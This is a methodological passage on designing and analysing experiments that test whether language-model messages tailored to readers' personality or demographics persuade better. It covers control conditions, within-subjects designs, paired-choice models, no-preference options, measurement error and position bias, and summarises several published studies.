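Without the neutral advertisement, the researchers would have seen a gap of 1.12 standard deviations between the matched and mismatched versions and might have credited it to good matching. The neutral version did at least as well as the matched one for most of the political spectrum. Only people with strong political views responded significantly better to the matched version than to the neutral one. The political advertisements stated their views openly, in a polarised country, and the researchers intended them to provoke. An invitation that stresses company over quiet will probably offend introverts much less.

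In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) made a similar comparison with text from a language model. They ran two online experiments in the United States, with 658 and 642 participants after excluding careless responders. Each participant read six short social media posts, each asking for donations to a different cancer research charity. Humans wrote three of the posts, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote the other three. In each set of three, one post addressed the participant's own demographic group, one addressed no particular group, and one addressed the opposite group.

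The researchers sorted people into 24 groups by age, gender, political leaning and religiosity. For mismatched posts, they reversed all four traits, so an older, religious, right-leaning man would see a post written for young, non-religious, left-leaning women. Middle-aged people have no opposite age, so the researchers picked "young" or "old" for them at random. The model's prompts differed only in the instruction to suit a named audience, and every post had to fit into 280 characters. Each charity appeared in every condition across participants, so a charity's popularity could not give one kind of post an advantage.

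This design resembles yoking, because a post written for one group served as the tailored text for its members and as the mismatched text for their opposites. However, differences in quality between posts do not fully cancel out, because posts for middle-aged people seem to have appeared only as tailored texts, since every mismatched profile was either young or old.

Participants could keep a 10-cent bonus or share it with the charities. They also marked each post "like", "neutral" or "dislike" and rated its persuasiveness from 1 to 7.

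In Study 1, sixteen students and graduates with training in behavioural science wrote the human posts. Tailored posts did not raise significantly more money than generic ones, but among people who donated, tailored posts received 3.8 percentage points more of the donated money than mismatched posts. Participants rated the model's tailored and generic posts as about equally persuasive, and its mismatched posts as less persuasive than its generic posts by about a third of a standard deviation.

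For Study 2, Caffier and colleagues reused the model's posts but recruited 164 members of the public as the human writers. Those who wrote tailored posts addressed people like themselves, and the ten most successful posts each won their writer $10. This time, tailored posts raised significantly more than either of the other two kinds.

| Outcome in Study 2 | Tailored | Generic | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
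| Share of the bonus donated, all posts | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Persuasiveness of the model's posts (1 to 7) | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |
| Persuasiveness of the human posts (1 to 7) | 4.53 | 4.40 | 4.44 |
| Reaction to the model's posts (−1 dislike, 1 like) | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Reaction to the human posts (−1 dislike, 1 like) | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

The model's tailored posts scored 0.38 points higher on persuasiveness than its mismatched ones. A study with only those two conditions would have reported a clear benefit from tailoring, but the generic posts scored just as well as the tailored ones. The simplest explanation is that mismatching made posts less persuasive and tailoring had no effect. Alternatively, writing for a named audience in 280 characters may have reduced the posts' general quality, and the tailored posts' better fit may have made up for it.

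Donations followed the opposite pattern. Mismatched posts raised about as much as generic ones, so nearly all of the gap between tailored and mismatched posts was a gain over generic text. That gain was about a quarter of a cent per post, combining human and model posts. For the model's posts alone, it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Reactions to the human posts seem to reflect quality more than tailoring. Posts tailored to the wrong group received almost as many likes as posts tailored to the right one. Both did better than generic posts, although the difference between mismatched and generic posts narrowly missed significance. One possible reason is that the instructions for tailored posts also told writers to think about what would convince them to donate, which may have made the posts better for everyone. If the experiment had compared only tailored and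 generic human posts, this advantage would have looked like an effect of tailoring.

Caffier and colleagues suggest that tailoring did better in Study 2 because the human writers knew their audience. This can't be the full explanation, because the model's posts were the same in both studies, yet their advantage in donations over generic posts was far from significant in Study 1 and nearly significant in Study 2. Different participants, or chance, could have produced some of the change.

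Having everyone read the same text removes differences in text quality, but matched and unmatched readers may still differ in how they rate any text. Meguellati and colleagues tested a model-written advertisement aimed at open personalities and found that matched people gave the product an average rating of 4.14, while unmatched people gave it 3.71. For an advertisement aimed at neuroticism, the averages were 3.84 for matched people and 4.00 for unmatched people, which was not a significant difference. The higher rating from open people might not be due to tailoring, since they might rate any advertisement more highly. To rule this out, researchers need to check how the same people rate a text that was not written for them.

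### One condition per person, or all of them

In the walking-group study, each person makes one choice, in one condition. Most of the persuasion experiments that Noels and colleagues surveyed also used separate groups for each condition (a between-subjects design). Caffier and colleagues instead showed every participant every condition (a within-subjects design).

Within-subjects designs are more precise because each person serves as their own control. Some people like every invitation and others like none, but this variation drops out when researchers compare each person's ratings with one another. If *r* is the correlation between a person's ratings in two conditions, a within-subjects study needs (1 − *r*)/2 times as many people as a study with two separate groups for the same precision. At a correlation of .5, 40 people would provide as much precision as 160 people split into two groups.

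The drawback is that one text can affect the response to the next, which researchers call carry-over. An introvert who has just read an invitation promising crowds and laughter may like a quiet one more because of the contrast. Someone who sees a lively and a calm version of the same invitation may also guess that the study is about personality and answer accordingly. Caffier and colleagues acknowledge that showing all six posts on one page may have encouraged people to compare them directly, which they would rarely do on social media.

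Carry-over is harder to avoid when the outcome is an impression that builds up over time. Participants in the exercise-message study by Hofer and colleagues received some messages written with personality scores and some written without them, so their overall impressions cannot be attributed to either kind. Testing such impressions properly requires separate groups that each receive only one kind of message.

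For single texts, varying the order helps. *Feasibility of generating structured motivational messages for tailored physical activity coaching* used an ABBA sequence, in which one kind of message comes first and last and the other kind comes twice in between. If people become steadily more tired or more generous, the change affects both kinds equally. Participants can still guess the purpose, and ABBA cannot correct for one kind of message having a stronger after-effect than the other. Participants in that study rated messages for fictional people in set scenarios, so it didn't test whether they preferred messages tailored to themselves.

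A compromise for the walking group would be to write invitations for two unrelated activities, such as the walks and a cookery class. Each person would choose between a generic text and one tailored to their own profile for one activity, and between a generic text and one tailored to someone else's profile for the other. The researchers would randomise which activity came first and which condition it had. They could then analyse everyone's first choice separately, as a between-subjects experiment free of carry-over. If the first choices and the full results disagree, carry-over is a likely cause, although with forty first choices the disagreement could easily be due to chance.

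### Assigning people and keeping them unaware

When groups are small, simple random assignment can easily put more extraverts in one than in the other. If extraverts like lively writing of any kind more than other people do, the imbalance would affect the gap between the groups even if matching the text to readers' traits had no effect.

The course text *Lesson 12 Experiments* gives the standard advice to "Block what you can" and "Randomize what you cannot." Blocking, also called stratified assignment, means sorting people by a trait that might matter and then randomising within each category. If twenty of forty participants are extraverts and the rest are introverts, the researchers randomly assign ten of each to each group. If they have already paired each introvert with an extravert, they should randomly choose ten pairs in which the extravert joins the experimental group and the introvert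 joins the control group, then do the reverse for the other ten. Tossing a separate coin for each pair would, on average, leave the groups less balanced in extraversion than ignoring the pairs.

A study with forty people can sensibly block on one or two traits at most, since splitting five traits into high and low would produce 32 categories. Randomisation balances the other traits on average, provided the assignment is truly random. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues left the Facebook studies by Matz and colleagues out of their review of 702 experiments partly because they doubted that people had been randomly assigned.

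Blinding means keeping people unaware of which text is which. Caffier and colleagues didn't tell participants who had written the posts or that some were personalised, and explained the study afterwards. In a double-blind study the researchers don't know either, so they can't give hints. Online, software can assign and display the texts without anyone's help. Whoever analyses the results can also work with groups labelled only A and B until the analysis is complete.

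Participants may still work out the purpose from the questions. In the advertisement experiment, Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues measured political views in an earlier screening stage, then gave people a short personality questionnaire as a decoy. The walking-group study is about personality, so its decoy questions would have to cover something else, such as politics or commuting.

At the end, the researchers can ask people which invitation they think was written for them and compare the two groups' answers. If people in both groups usually name the tailored text, its style probably revealed that it was tailored. A higher rate in the experimental group is harder to interpret, because people may have recognised the text by how well it suited them.

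## What a forced choice measures and how to ask for it

Each person in the walking-group study picks one of two invitations. The resulting choice share shows which text people choose more often. To work out how much more they like it, or how many of them like it more, researchers need a model of how people choose.

### From appeal to choice share

Suppose each invitation has a certain appeal for a reader, *a* for the tailored text and *b* for the generic one. The reader's impression on a particular occasion is that appeal plus random noise, which might come from a passing mood or a half-read sentence. The reader picks whichever invitation makes the better impression at that moment, so the less appealing text sometimes wins. How often it wins depends on the size of the gap *a* − *b* and on the shape of the noise. For one standard shape, called the extreme-value distribution, the probability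 of choosing the tailored text is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*))

where exp means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. This is a logistic function: it equals 50% when the two texts have equal appeal and approaches 100% as the tailored text pulls ahead. The same equation can be rearranged to recover the gap in appeal from a choice share:

*a* − *b* = ln(*P* / (1 − *P*))

The right-hand side is known as the log-odds.

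Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to a 1928 paper by Ernst Zermelo, who applied it to chess. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. If the noise follows a normal distribution instead, the result is the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which usually fits data about equally well.

| Choice share | Odds | Gap in appeal (log-odds) |
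|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 55% | 1.2 to 1 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 2.3 to 1 | 0.85 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |

Ten percentage points don't always represent the same difference in appeal. Going from 80% to 90% takes twice as large an increase in appeal as going from 50% to 60%.

The log-odds measure the gap in appeal relative to the noise, so they don't measure liking alone. In the invented study, 70% of the experimental group chose the tailored invitation, which gives log-odds of 0.85. If the same people had read the invitations on a crowded train and the noise had doubled, the log-odds would have halved and only about 60% would have chosen the tailored one, even though they liked it just as much. The standards organisation ASTM similarly warns that its procedure for testing which of two products people prefer does not directly measure how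 strong the preference is.

### What a share of 60% can mean

The formula describes one reader, or a group of readers who all feel the same way. Readers in real groups feel differently, and very different groups can produce the same share. Asking everyone to make the same choice a second time can help distinguish these groups.

| Readers | Choose the tailored text | Make the same choice twice |
|---|---|---|
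| Everyone slightly prefers the tailored text and picks it 60% of the time | 60% | 52% |
| A fifth always pick the tailored text, and the rest have no preference | 60% | 60% |
| Three fifths always pick the tailored text, and two fifths always pick the generic one | 60% | 100% |

The walking group's organisers would act differently in each case. If everyone slightly prefers the tailored text, they might as well tailor every invitation, though the benefit is small. If a fifth of people care a lot, they could tailor invitations for those people and send everyone else the generic text. If two fifths firmly prefer the generic text, tailoring every invitation would make it worse for them.

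The figures in the last column assume that people choose afresh the second time and don't just repeat an answer they remember. In general, if *P* is the overall share and *V* is the variance in choice probability across readers, the proportion who make the same choice twice is *P*² + (1 − *P*)² + 2*V*. Researchers who know *P* and this proportion can therefore calculate how much readers differ.

Even a perfectly consistent reader may choose an invitation just because they like one phrase in it. To find people who consistently prefer tailored text, researchers need several pairs of new texts, perhaps for walks, a cookery class and a choir. A study with one choice per person, like the invented one, can't distinguish the three groups in the table.

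### Ways of asking the question

The wording should match what the researchers want to know. People may prefer the wittier of two invitations but be more likely to attend if they get the one that mentions parking. ASTM's procedure allows questions about overall preference or about a particular attribute, and researchers should decide in advance which answer is the main outcome. The natural main question for this study is "Which invitation do you prefer?" Asking "Which feels more personal?" tests something else, as Kirk and colleagues showed by asking both in their experiment.

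A forced choice gets an answer from everyone, including people whose preference is too slight to volunteer. It is quick, and it stops people from giving both texts the same score out of politeness. But it records a random pick and a strong preference in the same way.

Researchers can offer "no preference" as a third answer, but they must then decide how to count the ties. Suppose 8 of 20 people choose the tailored invitation, 2 choose the generic one and 10 say they have no preference. If the researchers leave out the ties, the choice share is 80%. If they divide the ties equally, it is 65%. Either figure is defensible, so they should choose the rule before seeing any data and report all three counts.

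The standard Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow ties, but *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists several extensions that do. In Davidson's 1970 version, a tie is most likely when the two options are equally appealing, and an extra parameter represents how readily people declare one.

A graded question asks whether people strongly or slightly prefer one text. Without a middle option, it is still a forced choice, but it also records strength. It is hard to decide how much more a strong preference should count, and the choice can change the result. Suppose 14 people prefer the tailored invitation, 12 slightly and 2 strongly, while 6 people strongly prefer the generic one. If a strong preference counts double, the tailored text wins 16 to 12. If it counts triple, the two texts tie at 18. People also differ in how readily they choose "strongly". The simplest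 approach is to use the direction of preference as the main result and its strength as a supplement.

Separate ratings, for example from 0 to 100, show whether people like either text, which a choice between the two cannot. People may choose a tailored text 70% of the time because it is very good or because the alternative is bad. Ratings can also pick up differences too small to change many choices. However, two people who like a text equally may rate it 60 and 80, so researchers should compare the two ratings each person gives. Ties are common if the scale has few points, and a tie may mean only that the scale is too coarse to show a preference.

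Some evidence suggests that side-by-side comparison suits questions about real decisions. *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments Against Real-World Behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared several survey designs with a record of actual behavior. The design in which respondents evaluated two immigrants side by side came closest, with estimates within two percentage points of the real effects on average. Respondents read lists of the immigrants' attributes, so the finding may not carry over to choices between two pieces of prose.

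### People who report preferences between identical things

Food researchers have tested how well a "no preference" option works by giving people two samples of the same product. Jeon, Kim and colleagues ran such tests with more than 2,000 consumers in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not* (2003). In the experiments with identical potato chips and a single "no preference" option, only about 30% of people chose that option. Moving it on the answer sheet made no significant difference. Korean consumers chose it less often than Americans.

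One likely reason is that the question suggests there is a difference to find. When Jeon and colleagues offered two or three "no preference" answers, as many as 60% of people chose one. Changing only the answer options had a large effect, so the proportion who report no preference is a poor measure of how many people are indifferent.

In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2008), most people reported a preference between identical samples of chips, orange juice or cookies. Rating scales produced slightly fewer of these false preferences than a direct question did. A six-point scale produced the fewest, which Kim and colleagues attribute to its small number of categories. With fewer scores available, people are more likely to give both samples the same score by accident.

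Researchers can use the answers to identical pairs as a baseline. Suppose 35% of people prefer the first of two identical samples, 35% prefer the second and 30% report no preference. If two different products then produce 45%, 45% and 10%, the choices are still evenly split, but fewer people are indifferent. Different groups of people probably prefer different products, but a forced choice would have shown only a 50% share for each. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, note that such baselines can reveal groups of consumers with different tastes. They also found that an earlier statistical test gave too many false positives unless the baseline came from a very large sample, and they identified two tests that work with baselines from samples of ordinary size.

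The other use is to screen participants. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, describe removing people who report a preference between identical samples, because their other answers may be biased too. According to *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*, such screening often leaves only 20% to 35% of the sample, which in the walking-group study would be 8 to 14 of the 40 people. Those who remain may also be unusually careful readers, whose preferences may not match everyone else's.

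This method is harder to use with text, because readers can see that two invitations are identical, whereas nobody can see that two chips taste the same. The pairs of generic drafts described earlier could be used instead, but those drafts differ, so a preference between them isn't false and is a poor reason to exclude anyone. The pairs are still useful as a baseline for how often people say "no preference" when neither text is tailored.

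### Careless answers and repeated pairs

Some choices don't reflect what a person prefers, because people misread, click on the wrong side or stop paying attention. Suppose the true choice share is *p*, and a fraction *s* of choices come out the wrong way round. The observed share is then

*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*s*

If *p* is 60% and *s* is 0.2, the observed share is 48% + 8%, or 56%, so its distance from 50% shrinks from 10 points to 6. In general, the observed distance is the true distance multiplied by 1 − 2*s*. Errors in sorting people into personality types shrink the gap between matched and mismatched groups in the same way. Someone who clicks at random still makes the right choice half the time, so *s* would be 0.2 if 40% of choices were random clicks.

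Researchers can estimate *s* by asking the same question twice. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, rerunning eight published political science studies with 3,289 new respondents. In a conjoint survey, people choose between two options, such as candidates or housing developments, whose attributes the researchers vary at random. Each respondent made five choices and then saw the first pair again with the left and right options swapped. On average, people picked the same option 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random clicking. Across the eight studies, the rate ranged from 73% to 81%.

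These respondents had passed an attention check, so the inconsistency was not limited to people who were obviously ignoring the questions. They also did not seem to recognise the repeated question, since none of the 9,472 respondents across all the surveys reported noticing it.

If errors on the two occasions are independent, people give the same answer twice when both answers are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − *s*)² + *s*². An agreement rate of 75% implies that *s* is about 15%. Researchers can then correct the observed share:

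*p* = (observed share − *s*) / (1 − 2*s*)

With *s* at 15%, the experimental group's figure in the invented study would rise from 70% to about 79%, and the control group's would stay at 50%. The estimated fit effect would rise from 20 points to about 29.

The correction doesn't strengthen the evidence, because it magnifies the uncertainty along with the estimate. It is also imprecise in a small study. If 30 of 40 people repeated their choice, the agreement rate would be 75%, but the data would be compatible with rates from about 62% to 88%, which correspond to *s* between 6% and 26%. The figure is more useful for planning a study. If a short questionnaire puts 18% of people in the wrong personality type, 15% of choices are reversed, and the two kinds of error are independent, a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 0.64 × 0.70 × 20, or about 9 points. The study then needs about five times as many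 people to detect the gap as it would without these errors.

These reversals may not all be errors. The correction assumes that each person has a fixed preference and sometimes reports it wrongly. In the Bradley-Terry model, someone who finds two texts almost equally appealing will often change their mind, and neither answer is a mistake. If near-indifference were the main cause of reversals, people should be more consistent when the options differ more. Clayton and colleagues looked for this and found no systematic pattern except in artificially extreme cases, which supports a roughly constant error rate. But two invitations by the same model to the same walk may be much more alike than two political candidates. If so, the correction could turn real indifference into an apparently strong preference.

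Error rates differed between people, and younger, male and non-white respondents were often less consistent. Random assignment doesn't correct for this when a study compares different kinds of people. If introverts answered more carelessly than extraverts, tailoring would seem to work less well for introverts. Clayton and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the error rate separately for each subgroup. When they corrected thousands of subgroup differences from the eight studies, about 82% grew, 12% shrank and 5% changed direction.

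For the walking group, the simplest check is to repeat the pair after some unrelated questions, with the invitations' positions swapped. In one survey, 87% to 97% of people gave the same answer to fixed-choice questions about policy and party when asked again about a week later, compared with 79.5% for conjoint choices. A choice between two short invitations could fall anywhere in this range, so using the 15% figure from political surveys would be risky.

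Market researchers sometimes analyse only the people who choose the same product twice. An article in the industry magazine Quirk's reports that this approach found 13 additional significant differences in a database of 119 tests. But people who are guessing will choose the same product twice half the time. If 70% of participants were guessing, 35% of the sample would be included by chance, more than the 30% with a real preference. Consistency may also depend on the test. *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing* (Lam, King and colleagues, 2015) found that even people who were consistent within one kind of taste test were inconsistent between kinds.

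### Tuning for one person or for everyone

The experiment by Kirk and colleagues applies several of these measures to the same people. Two of its four models, mentioned earlier, are a generic base model and one with the participant's details in its prompt. The researchers fine-tuned the other two, or trained them further, on ratings that 1,500 people had given to chatbot replies two years earlier. One learned from everybody's ratings pooled together. The other learned from the same ratings but also developed a short numerical code for each person, which it used when replying to that person.

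The 530 participants, all from the original 1,500, talked to the four unnamed models side by side in four conversations: one on any topic, one about their values, one about a controversial subject and one about their emotional wellbeing. They picked their favourite of the four opening replies before the conversations could diverge.

| Model | Share of first choices | Implied share against the base model |
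|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the individual | 31.8% | 59% |
| Tuned on pooled preferences | 28.5% | 56% |
| Base model | 22.0% | 50% |
| Prompted with the participant's profile | 17.7% | 45% |

The last column extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options, using a rule that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 and that Hamilton and colleagues also discuss. Under this rule, the ratio of two options' shares doesn't depend on which other options are available. The implied share for the individually tuned model is 31.8 / (31.8 + 22.0), or 59%. The rule can fail when two options are very similar, because the same people tend to favor both and must split their choices. The two fine-tuned models learned from the same ratings, so each might have done better against the base model alone.

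Individual tuning reached 59% against the base model, and the pooled model reached 56% without a code for the individual. The pooled model had learned what people in general like, which is the advantage in quality that the earlier sections called *q*. On the log-odds scale, pooled tuning accounts for roughly 70% of the individually tuned model's advantage over the base model. With only the base model for comparison, all of that advantage could easily be credited to tailoring. The pooled model is therefore the more informative control, and against it the individually tuned model's implied share is only about 53%.

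The gap between the two fine-tuned models was small on every measure of preference.

| Measure | Individually tuned model | Pooled model | Significant difference after correction for multiple tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of being the favourite opening reply, relative to the base model | 1.46 | 1.31 | Narrowly missed |
| Odds of being ranked first after the conversation, relative to the base model | 1.7 | 1.6 | No |
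| Rating from 0 to 100, relative to the base model | +5.78 | +4.33 | Yes |
| Hypothetical weekly payment, relative to the base model | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | Narrowly missed |

Participants also rated the individually tuned model 1.77 points higher for how engaging it was and 1.45 points higher for how personalised it seemed, and both differences were significant. The 100-point scales detected a difference that did not show up in the rankings, but one or two points seems too small to matter much.

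Even this gap may not measure fit exactly. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already be somewhat personalised, because people tend to bring up the same topics in the same style, and the model may have learned which responses people prefer when they ask such questions. That would make individual tuning look less useful than it is. The researchers also trained the two models with different procedures, which could have affected quality as well as fit. A sharper control, which the experiment did not include, would be to run the individually tuned model with another participant's code, the equivalent of mismatched text.

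The participants' own answers were not entirely consistent. After each conversation they both ranked and rated the models. They gave the highest rating to the model they ranked first in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. Ignoring ties, the rankings and ratings put about 79% of pairs of models in the same order, close to the 77% agreement in the conjoint surveys. Such random inconsistency averages out over nearly 2,000 trials, but a single answer does not reliably show what one person prefers.

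The prompting result should be read with the most caution. It pools the two kinds of profile described earlier. Replies based on demographic facts alone had an average rating of 52, while replies that also drew on a summary of the person's preferences averaged 59. The base model also averaged about 59, so the poor overall result seems to come mostly from the demographic prompts. Kirk and colleagues note that they used small models with openly available weights (Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters) and did not optimise the prompts. They expect prompting to work better in the most capable models and do not regard their result as a general verdict against it.

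### When a choice share says nothing about tailoring

A forced choice among tailored texts doesn't necessarily test tailoring. In the first of two studies by Meguellati and colleagues, 400 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw four one-line advertisements for an imaginary phone. Two were aimed at people high in openness and two at people high in neuroticism. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, wrote one of each pair, and the other was a human-written advertisement from an earlier study. Participants rated one of the four, then saw all four together and picked their favourite, and finally filled in a personality questionnaire.

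| Aimed at | Written by a human | Written by the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31.8% | 26.2% | 58.0% |
| Neuroticism | 17.0% | 24.9% | 42.0% |
| Total | 48.9% | 51.1% | |

The 51.1% for model-written advertisements compares the model with human writers. All four advertisements were aimed at a trait, with no generic one for comparison, so the figure suggests that the model wrote about as well as the humans. It would be the same even if nobody had picked an advertisement that suited their personality.

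The 58% for openness looks more relevant, and *How Good are LLMs in Generating Personalized Advertisements?* (2024), a shorter version of the study, concluded that model-written advertisements aimed at openness had a positive effect on engagement and preferences. But Meguellati and colleagues report the choices only for the whole sample. They use only the ratings from the first task to compare people whose personality matched the advertisement with people whose personality didn't.

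Without that breakdown, the choices are compatible with any relationship between personality and preference. Suppose half the participants were high in openness. The openness advertisements would receive 58% overall in all of these cases:

| Choice of an openness advertisement by people high in openness | By everyone else | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 38% | The advertisements suit the people they are aimed at |
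| 58% | 58% | Personality makes no difference |
| 38% | 78% | The advertisements put off the people they are aimed at |

The middle case is quite plausible, since novelty and imagination are attractive in a phone whatever the buyer's personality. The missing breakdown would be easy to produce, because every participant made a choice and completed the questionnaire. Researchers would compare how often people high in openness chose an openness advertisement with how often everyone else did. A difference would suggest fit, and general quality could not explain it, because everyone chose from the same four texts.

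The second study left out personality. Meguellati and colleagues showed 800 people a human-made advertisement and an AI-made one side by side, both with pictures, and asked which they preferred. Each group of 200 saw advertisements built on a different principle of persuasion. People chose the AI version 63.0% of the time when the advertisements appealed to authority, 62.5% when they appealed to the product's popularity and 59.5% when they appealed to reason. When the advertisements stressed scarcity, people chose the AI version 51.5% of the time, which was not significantly different from half.

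Each principle seems to have had only one pair of advertisements, and one of the researchers picked the AI version from the output of three models. The results could therefore depend heavily on particular pictures or slogans. When participants guessed afterwards which advertisement came from AI, 75.5% were right about the popularity pair but only 31% about the scarcity pair, so the pairs differed in more than the principle they used.

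Across all four groups, people chose the AI advertisements 59.1% of the time. The results of the experiment by Kirk and colleagues imply the same share for the individually tuned model against the base model, but the models that produced these advertisements had no information about the people choosing.

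## Where each option appears

If the walking-group researchers always put the tailored invitation on the right, a choice share of 70% could mean that people like tailored invitations or that they tend to pick whatever is on the right. This tendency to choose an option because of where or when it appears is called position bias. Researchers can rarely prevent it, but they can stop it from favouring either text by counterbalancing, or showing each text equally often in each position.

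### Options side by side

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI. The content of the proposals varied at random, so the one on the left, labelled "Proposal 1", was no better on average than the one on the right. Across 128,151 choices, people picked the left-hand proposal 55.8% of the time. Lundgren and Tallberg note that a bias of this size towards the left-hand option is common in such surveys.

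In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the bias instead favoured the last position. The four models appeared in random order in positions A to D, so each position would have received about 25% of first ranks if position had no effect. Models in positions A, B and C were ranked first 24.1%, 23.2% and 24.1% of the time, and those in D 28.6%, the only significant difference. (Language models playing the same participants showed a much larger bias, towards A.) The 3.6 points by which D exceeded 25% are slightly more than the 3.3-point gap between the individually tuned and pooled models when people chose their favourite opening reply. If the individually tuned model had always been in position D, the effect of position could have looked like a benefit of tuning.

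Researchers can't assume which side of the screen people will favour and correct for it afterwards. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who read from left to right may pay more attention to the right of the screen. This can't be a general rule, because people in the regulation survey also read mainly from left to right but favoured the left.

People who favour the left can also cancel out people who favour the right, so an overall share may not show either habit. Clayton and colleagues tested for such habits in three studies by asking people to make the same choice twice and randomly deciding whether to swap the sides the second time.

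| Study | Same choice, sides unchanged | Same choice, sides swapped |
|---|---|---|
| First | 89.0% | 86.5% |
| Second | 86.1% | 83.3% |
| Third | 85.8% | 83.5% |

If moving an option to the other side changes a person's probability of choosing it by *d*, and their two answers are otherwise independent, swapping the sides reduces agreement by *d*² on average. A drop of 2.5 points implies that *d* is about 16 points, so a typical person with no preference between the options would pick their favoured side about 58% of the time. Some of the drop could instead come from people remembering which side they clicked.

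People may still have a position bias even if they usually make the same choice after the options are swapped. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), people compared answers from language models, and the researchers repeated 10% of the comparisons with the options swapped. People made the same choice more than 90% of the time. But if one answer is clearly better, people will choose it on either side, so the same people might be less consistent when choosing between two similar invitations.

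### Options one after the other

When people see one option at a time, the second can seem less novel or be easier to remember. *Effect of product branding, age and sex of rater* (Hunt, 1993) analysed a test in which 8,000 shoppers chewed one gum for 12 minutes, drank some water, waited six minutes and chewed another. Each of the ten gums came first as often as it came second. When the gums had no wrappers, 63.4% of shoppers preferred the first one they tried, compared with 58.2% when the brand was visible.

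The bias also depended on the question. Only about 54% picked the first gum as sweeter or softer, and people were more likely to say that the second gum stuck to their teeth, so the bias was more than a habit of answering "the first one" to everything.

Other tests have found the opposite bias. Penny, Hunt and Twyman (1972) examined 463 paired tests of food, household products and toiletries. The first product won by at least two percentage points in 31% of the tests and the second in 36%, with little or no difference in the rest. *In the real world, people prefer their last whisky when tasting options in a long sequence* reports the result in its title from tastings held over ten years. The setting may also matter. In *Effects of Test Location and Sample Number on the Liking Ratings*, serving order considerably affected ratings of almond drinks and vegan ramen at a test site, but not at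 home.

One explanation is that people rely on order more when the options are hard to tell apart. Hunt describes a 1956 experiment with four pairs of whiskeys, ranging from identical to very different. The preference for the first whiskey was strongest for the identical pair and not significant for the most different one. The weaker bias with visible brands fits this explanation, since a brand gives people something else to judge by. But women showed more bias than men, although Hunt had expected them to show less on the grounds that they distinguish tastes better.

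If the explanation is right, two invitations to the same walk, written by the same model, could produce a fairly large bias. Showing them side by side at least lets people reread either one.

### What counterbalancing does to the choice share

Suppose people have no preference and pick the right-hand invitation with probability *r*. If the tailored invitation is on the right for a share *w* of them, its expected choice share is

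*wr* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*)

When *w* is one half, this equals ½(*r* + 1 − *r*), which is exactly 50% however strong the bias is.

A real preference changes the result. In the logistic model from the previous section, a position bias multiplies the odds of choosing a text when it is on the favoured side and divides them by the same factor when it is on the other side. Suppose 60% of people would choose the tailored text if position had no effect (odds of 1.5 to 1), and position alone would split choices 80/20 in favour of the right (odds of 4 to 1).

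- With the tailored text on the right, the odds are 1.5 × 4 = 6, which gives a share of 85.7%.
- With the tailored text on the left, the odds are 1.5 / 4 = 0.375, which gives a share of 27.3%.

The average is 56.5%, not 60%. Appearing on the favoured side raises an option's share by about 26 points, but appearing on the other side lowers it by about 33, because a share already above half has less room to rise than to fall.

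| Split from position alone | Average share if the true share is 60% | Average share if the true share is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| 60/40 | 59.6% | 69.3% |
| 70/30 | 58.5% | 67.2% |
| 80/20 | 56.5% | 63.6% |

Counterbalancing keeps position bias from looking like a preference for either text, but a strong bias still makes a real preference look smaller. This shrinkage is negligible for biases of the size that Lundgren and Tallberg found.

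The loss also depends on why people favour one side. An 80/20 split could arise because 60% of people always click on the right and the rest choose based on the text. Those who always click on the right would then pick the tailored text half the time. If 60% of the others preferred it, the average share choosing it would be 54%.

### Coin flips and equal numbers

The simplest way to vary position is to flip a coin for each person. Over many studies, this puts the tailored text on each side equally often, but the split in one small study can be uneven. With 20 people, coin flips give a 10–10 split only about 18% of the time, and a split of 14–6 or more uneven about 11.5% of the time.

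Suppose people pick the right-hand option 60% of the time, and the tailored text is on the right in 14 of the 20 comparisons. Its expected share is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40%, or 54%, even if nobody prefers tailored text. If the control group had the reverse split, its expected share would be 46%, and the 8-point difference between the groups would look like a fit effect even though there is none.

Exact counterbalancing avoids this by putting the tailored text on the right for exactly ten people in each group. It requires nothing extra and removes an obvious objection to the result, but it improves precision only modestly, because most of the uncertainty in a small study comes from the choices themselves. If people have no preference between the texts, exact balance reduces the variance of the choice share by 4% when position alone splits choices 60/40, and by 36% when it splits them 80/20.

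Equal numbers matter more when researchers want to know about individuals. Kessels, who studies experimental design at the universities of Antwerp and Maastricht, gives the example of a packaging experiment for Procter & Gamble in Mexico. Random ordering was nearly balanced across all participants but could be quite unbalanced for any one of them, so people with identical preferences could appear to have different ones.

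For example, if each person makes four choices and a coin flip decides which side the tailored text appears on each time, it will be on the same side all four times for one person in eight. If that person always clicks on the right, they could seem to prefer the tailored text every time, or never. If the tailored text instead appears twice on each side, the same person will choose it 50% of the time.

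### Balancing position against topic and text

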